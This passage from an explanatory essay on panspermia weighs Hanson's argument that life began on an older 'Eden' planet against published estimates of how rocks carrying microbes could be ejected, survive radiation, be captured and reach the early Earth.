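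None of these figures includes the chance of transfer. The odds for Eden are the factor multiplied by R and by the average number of suitable young planets that each living Eden seeds. With a factor of 64 and R equal to one, the odds favor Eden only if living Edens seed, on average, more than one such planet per 64 Edens.

### The Sun's birth cluster

Hanson next argues that a group of newborn stars' chance of catching a life-bearing rock is proportional to the number of stars in it. If life then spreads within the group, one arrival seeds many planets. Panspermia therefore predicts that the Sun was born in a large group, as it apparently was.

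The evidence comes from meteorites, which preserve traces of short-lived radioactive elements from when the Sun formed. According to Scientific American, the winds of massive stars carry aluminium-26 and exploding stars produce iron-60. One team simulated the birth of Sun-like stars in clouds of different sizes and found that the meteorites fit a cloud containing massive stars. Another argued that the cluster must have been very large, because a supernova close to the forming Solar System is so rare. Hanson quotes a comparison with the Orion molecular cloud complex, which has enough gas for at least 100,000 stars like the Sun.

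That may overstate the size. About one star in a hundred is massive enough to have these effects, so a cluster of several hundred stars would normally contain a few. Desch (2024) places the Sun's birth somewhere like the outskirts of the Orion Nebula, which is a small part of the larger complex. He thinks the Solar System probably inherited its radioactive elements from its parent cloud, with additions from massive stars, and ended up with a typical amount of aluminium-26. If so, explaining the meteorites does not require a rare nearby explosion.

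Even if the Sun formed in a very large cluster, that would be only modest evidence for panspermia, because many stars form in large clusters whether or not they receive life. If, for example, a third of Sun-like stars form in large clusters, then the Sun's birth in one would favour panspermia by a factor of three at most.

### Panspermia siblings and UFO reports

Hanson's last argument starts from reports of unidentified flying objects. He finds the most dramatic ones hard to explain as honest mistakes, which leaves a long-running hoax, secret human technology or aliens. Aliens nearby would be odd in a universe that otherwise looks empty. He thinks they would most plausibly be panspermia siblings, life that the same source seeded on other planets in the Sun's birth cluster.

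Siblings with advanced life can exist even if such life arises only once per million galaxies, because that figure covers the whole series of steps. The early steps happened once, on Eden, and the results were then copied to many planets, including Earth. Each sibling needs to complete only the later steps, so a second civilization in the cluster is far more likely than one that starts from dead matter.

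How much seeding raises a planet's chance of producing a civilization depends on how many hard steps remain. If each has an expected wait of ten windows, which is short for a hard step, a seeded planet with four steps left succeeds about once in 240,000 tries, so even 100,000 suitable planets would probably produce no civilization. With six steps left, the chance is one in 720 million. Sibling civilizations are therefore likely only if nearly all the difficulty lay on Eden, which conflicts with the six steps on Earth that Hanson uses to reach 4,096.

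The UFO argument also depends on the reports, which are evidence about where life began only if some of them describe alien craft. Kelsey Johnson, an astronomer quoted in the University of Virginia's *Are we alone?*, had no immediate explanation for a few cases in files released by the US Department of Defense, but stressed that "unexplained" does not mean "extraterrestrial". Hanson's story also requires an older civilization that declined to expand, travelled here and now lets itself be glimpsed but not clearly seen. In 2021 he gave such a story a prior probability of at least one in 10,000. His other three arguments do not depend on the UFO reports.

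### Counting observers

Turchin (2020), in *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia*, argues from the number of observers instead of from Earth's history. He imagines two galaxies, with life starting once in each. In one, life cannot cross between stars, so only one planet has life. In the other, it spreads to 10 billion planets within a few billion years. If a living planet has the same chance of producing observers in both galaxies, an observer who does not know which galaxy they are in should bet on the second at 10 billion to one. Even if panspermia works in extremely few possible universes, most observers could still live where it works.

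The argument is straightforward if both galaxies exist, since it only assumes that an observer is a random member of the whole population. But if there is just one universe, and we don't know whether its physics allows life to travel between stars, the argument needs the self-indication assumption, the principle that one's own existence is evidence for theories with more observers. Nick Bostrom devised the presumptuous philosopher of Turchin's title as an objection to that principle. In his story, physicists are about to test two theories of the universe, and the philosopher tells them not to bother, because one theory implies a trillion times as many observers and so must be right. Turchin replies that the universe is probably large enough to contain regions of both kinds, which would make the self-indication assumption unnecessary. However, a large universe contains both kinds only if the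 conditions for panspermia vary from place to place.

Turchin also accepts that counting observers favours panspermia only if the origin of life is very hard nearly everywhere, because a universe where life starts easily has many observers too. The argument supports a different kind of panspermia from Hanson's. Turchin's figure of 10 billion comes from life spreading across a whole galaxy, while Hanson's Eden seeds one cluster, so the multiplier would be thousands of planets, or perhaps 100,000. A galaxy full of planets with life would also make the lack of visible alien civilizations harder to explain, and Turchin infers that most civilizations destroy themselves or hide. Hanson's version avoids that problem because both the first life and its transfer are rare.

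## Whether life could have travelled to the young Solar System

An earlier home, Eden, would give life more time to complete hard steps, but life would then have to travel to the young Solar System. Eden is the better explanation only if the gain outweighs the odds against that journey. In Hanson's formula, the gain is R × 2ᴺ, where R accounts for the greater number of suitable planets and 2ᴺ for the extra time. In the Overcoming Bias post that introduced the formula, he adds that if one arrival seeds S stars in a birth cluster, the case for panspermia improves by a factor of S. He grants that the usual estimates of transfer between stars are low, but he does not work through the formula with a number.

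### Davies's version of the argument

Davies quantified the same trade-off in 2003. If the origin of life took n hard steps, the Tⁿ rule gives Mars an advantage over Earth of (T_Mars/T_Earth)ⁿ. Davies allows 100 million years for Earth and 600 million for Mars, which favours Mars by a factor of 6 for each hard step. The need for a journey barely reduces this advantage, because he expects living cells to cross from an inhabited Mars about once every million years.

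A planet of another star could have had 10 billion years for life to develop, about 100 times as long as Earth's 100 million, which multiplies the chance of success by about 100 for each hard step. But Melosh estimated that a rock from an Earth-like planet of another star had only a 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ chance of hitting Earth in 4.5 billion years. Davies lowers this to allow for radiation damage on the way, and gets an average wait of more than 10¹⁶ years for a living arrival. The chance of one within Earth's 100 million years is then below 10⁻⁸. Four hard steps give an advantage of 100⁴, or 10⁸, which at best cancels this, so there must be more than four for an interstellar origin to be more likely than one on Earth.

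Davies applies Carter's reasoning to the whole Galaxy and finds that it allows fewer than four hard steps. Intelligent life has appeared between a quarter and half of the way through the period in which the Galaxy can produce it. If there were many hard steps, it should have appeared near the end. Davies concludes that an interstellar origin is not plausible.

Hanson avoids this conclusion because he does not derive his estimate of at least ten hard steps from dates. The deadline in his later model also puts today close to the end of the period in which new life can appear, which explains why the dates need not limit the count. This reasoning is consistent, but it makes Eden depend on an unmeasured count and an unobserved deadline.

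Mars is also still a candidate for where life began. On Davies's figures, Eden's advantage over Mars is only a factor of about 17 per hard step, so it takes seven steps to make up for a transfer chance of 10⁻⁸. With five or six steps, Eden is a more likely origin than Earth but a less likely one than Mars.

### The journey of a rock

For life to leave an inhabited planet, an impact must eject rock without sterilizing it. This is possible near the surface, where the reflected shock wave ejects rock it has barely compressed. Turyshev (2026), in *Natural Lithopanspermia to Earth*, sets the limit for a survivable launch at about 1 to 3 gigapascals, based on tests with the hardy bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans*. Most such rocks escape their planet but not their star, because leaving Earth takes 11 km/s and leaving the Sun from Earth's orbit takes 42 km/s. They orbit the star until a giant planet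 ejects them, which takes about 50 million years on average in the estimate Davies uses.

Radiation is the main danger in flight. Turyshev estimates how much rock must cover the cells:

| Flight time | Depth of rock needed |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 years | 1 mm to 1 cm |
| 100 to 10,000 years | 1 to 10 cm |
| 100,000 to 10 million years | 0.5 to 1 m |
| 100 million years or more | Far more than 1 m |

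About 1% of the rocks that leave Mars can reach Earth within 16,000 years, so a fairly small rock could protect microbes inside it. Microbes from another star would usually need at least a metre of rock around them. Extra thickness helps only up to a point, because rock is itself slightly radioactive. Kakharov and Loeb (2026), in *Galactic panspermia by interstellar objects*, calculate that a large population of very resistant frozen cells has a 12% chance of still having a living member after 10 million years, a 4.4% chance after 100 million and about a one in 10 million chance after a billion. Ordinary spores have almost no chance of lasting 100 million years.

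These limits restrict where Eden could have been. Hanson would look towards the centre of the Galaxy, where stars are closer together. A simulation by Gobat and colleagues, described on the blog Centauri Dreams, also found that panspermia is most likely there. But Hanson points out that a rock moving at 30 km/s covers only 100 light years in a million years. In 100 million years it would cover 10,000 light years, less than half the distance from the Galaxy's centre to the Sun.

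The next obstacle is capture, because a passing rock stays in the Solar System only if it loses speed, usually by swinging past a giant planet in the reverse of the slingshot that spacecraft use. Adams and Napier (2022), in *Transfer of Rocks between Planetary Systems*, draw on 500 million simulated encounters and find that, for fast rocks, the Solar System's capture area shrinks as the sixth power of their speed. Turyshev puts the limit for efficient capture at about 4 km/s. Rocks from the wider Galaxy typically arrive at 40 km/s or more, and at 40 km/s the capture area is about a million times smaller than at 4 km/s. Within a birth cluster, stars pass each other at about 1 km/s, which is below Turyshev's limit.

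Few captured rocks stay in the Solar System. Half leave within about a million years, and only about one in 10,000 ever hits Earth. The atmosphere heats the outer layers of a falling rock, so cells must lie at least 2 to 5 cm deep to survive. The survivors must then reach somewhere they can live. Adams and Napier call the chance of this f_seed and do not estimate it, because there is no evidence to base an estimate on.

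### How many planets one living planet seeds

Turyshev takes his figures for the whole journey from Adams and Napier. They expect 3 × 10⁻⁵ seedings of Earth from within the birth cluster and 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ from the wider Galaxy, each multiplied by f_seed. They give both figures per receiving planet and assume that every other star has a planet shedding rocks containing living cells.

The birth cluster looks much more promising because its stars were close together and slow. *Interstellar planetesimals* (2022) cites an estimate that 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ bodies heavier than 10 kg could have passed between the Solar System and a single neighbour. Almost all of these would have been lifeless. Adams and Napier's expected number falls to about 10⁻⁹ unless life arose on a sibling star's planet before the cluster dispersed, which took at most about 100 million years. A sibling is also the same age as the Sun,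 so it cannot supply the billions of extra years that Eden is meant to provide. Eden's rocks therefore had to come from outside the cluster, at the high speeds of the wider Galaxy.

Adams and Spergel, in *Lithopanspermia in Star Forming Clusters* (2005), were much more optimistic about seeding from outside. They calculated that a young cluster is 18 times as likely to receive life from elsewhere as to produce its own within 10 million years. They also calculated that Earth should have seeded about 0.9 habitable worlds around other stars in about 4 billion years, if every arrival takes hold. This second figure does not count transfers of life to Earth or its cluster.

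| Estimate | What it counts | Donors with life | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and Napier, birth cluster | Seedings per receiving planet | All | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Adams and Napier, wider Galaxy, 4.5 billion years | Seedings per receiving planet | All | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Davies, wider Galaxy, 100 million years | Living arrivals per receiving planet | All | Below 10⁻⁸ |
| Adams and Spergel, birth cluster | Planets seeded per inhabited planet | One | 0.001 to 1.6 |
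| Adams and Spergel, wider Galaxy, 4 billion years | Planets seeded per inhabited planet | One (Earth) | 0.9 |

Hanson's comparison requires the average number of planets seeded per inhabited planet. Figures per receiving planet can be used instead if every star has one planet that could send life and one that could receive it. The two averages are then equal, because each seeding has one sender and one receiver. Adams and Napier assume a living planet around every star, so no further factor of R applies to their figure.

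The nearly two-billion-fold gap between 0.9 and 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ therefore comes mostly from two inputs, not from the difference in what the two estimates count. Adams and Spergel assume that Earth sheds 10 life-bearing rocks a year, or 40 billion in 4 billion years, while Adams and Napier allow about 30,000 per star. Adams and Spergel also assume that the rocks meet binary stars, which capture fast ones much more easily than a single star with planets does. Adams and Napier use the Solar System as the target, which makes the capture rate about 7,500 times lower. Smaller differences, mainly in the density of stars, narrow the gap slightly.

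The lower capture rate is the right one for Earth, because the Sun has no companion star. The lower number of rocks is harder to defend. Adams and Napier cite a rate of about 15 life-bearing rocks a year, or about 70 billion over the Solar System's age. They calculate that these rocks total about 10⁻¹³ of Earth's mass, then apply that fraction to the 10¹⁶ rocks of all sizes that a planetary system ejects, which reduces the 70 billion to 1,000. But most of the ejected mass is in a few huge bodies, whereas the life-bearing rocks weigh about 10 kg each. The 30,000 they use is a compromise between 1,000 and a higher limit based on the total mass of living things on Earth.

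Turyshev treats the two figures as optimistic upper limits. If 15 rocks a year is correct, the figure for the wider Galaxy should be about two million times higher, before accounting for cells that die on the way. The birth-cluster figure would rise too, but the Sun's sibling stars formed at about the same time as the Sun, so life around them would have had no extra time to evolve.

### Time gained against the odds of transfer

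A comparison for Earth can be made by taking Adams and Napier's figure for the wider Galaxy, correcting the number of rocks, and adding the limits on timing and survival. Life had to arrive within about the first 0.4 billion years. If cells last no more than 100 million years in space, only rocks launched within 100 million years of arrival count. Cells also need about a metre of rock around them. On the size distribution that Adams and Spergel use, rocks with a radius of at least a metre are about 100 times rarer than rocks of at least 10 kg.

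| Step in the calculation | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure for the wider Galaxy | | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 15 life-bearing rocks a year | × 2 million | 10⁻³ |
| Arrival in the first 0.4 of 4.5 billion years | ÷ 11 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Launch within the previous 100 million years | ÷ 45 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Radius of at least a metre | ÷ 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Six hard steps before the first known life | × 7 million | About 0.1 |

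The odds are then roughly 8 to 1 against Eden, even if life establishes itself every time it arrives. The transfer chance of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is close to Davies's estimate, which would be at most 4 × 10⁻⁸ over the same 0.4 billion years.

The odds depend most on the number of hard steps that life had to complete before it appeared on Earth. Each step multiplies the odds in favour of Eden by about 14, the ratio of 5.5 billion years to 0.4 billion. Seven steps would slightly favour Eden, but with Adams and Napier's published number of rocks it would take thirteen. With only one early step, the odds against Eden are millions to one. Hanson's factor of 2ᴺ is much weaker, because it assumes only that Eden doubles the total time. At two per step, it would take 26 steps to offset a transfer chance of 2 × 10⁻⁸. Ten steps, his minimum in 2020, give a factor of only 1,024, and the twelve he assumed later give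 4,096.

The date of the first life matters nearly as much. With six early steps, the odds are about 4 to 1 in favour of Eden if life took 0.2 billion years to appear, but about 240 to 1 against it if life took 0.8 billion years. The capture rate could also reverse the result. At the higher rate for binary stars, four early steps would be enough to favour Eden, but that rate would apply to Earth only if the Sun once had a companion.

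The chance that an arrival takes hold can only reduce the odds for Eden. If one arrival in a thousand succeeds, Eden needs two or three more early steps to compensate. Hanson's factor S raises the odds, but it is probably small. In Adams and Spergel's standard case, an inhabited system seeds between 0.001 and 1.6 others in its cluster, so S lies between about 1 and 3. In their model, life can reach most of a cluster's systems if rocks leave their systems slowly, baseball-sized pieces can protect cells, and ten times as many captured rocks reach planets.

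The gas disc around the newborn Sun might have improved the odds of capture. Hanson suspected that the material around young stars would help to catch passing rocks, and Adams and Napier find that discs capture slow rocks very efficiently. They expect no living cells to have arrived this way, because a disc lasts only 3 to 5 million years and the sibling stars' planets would still have been lifeless. That objection does not apply to an Eden billions of years old. If their formula holds at 40 km/s, the disc would have caught several hundred times as many rocks from the wider Galaxy as the planets did in the next 4.5 billion years. The cells would then have had to survive as the gas slowed them from that speed, and to stay viable inside a comet or asteroid until Earth had formed and cooled.
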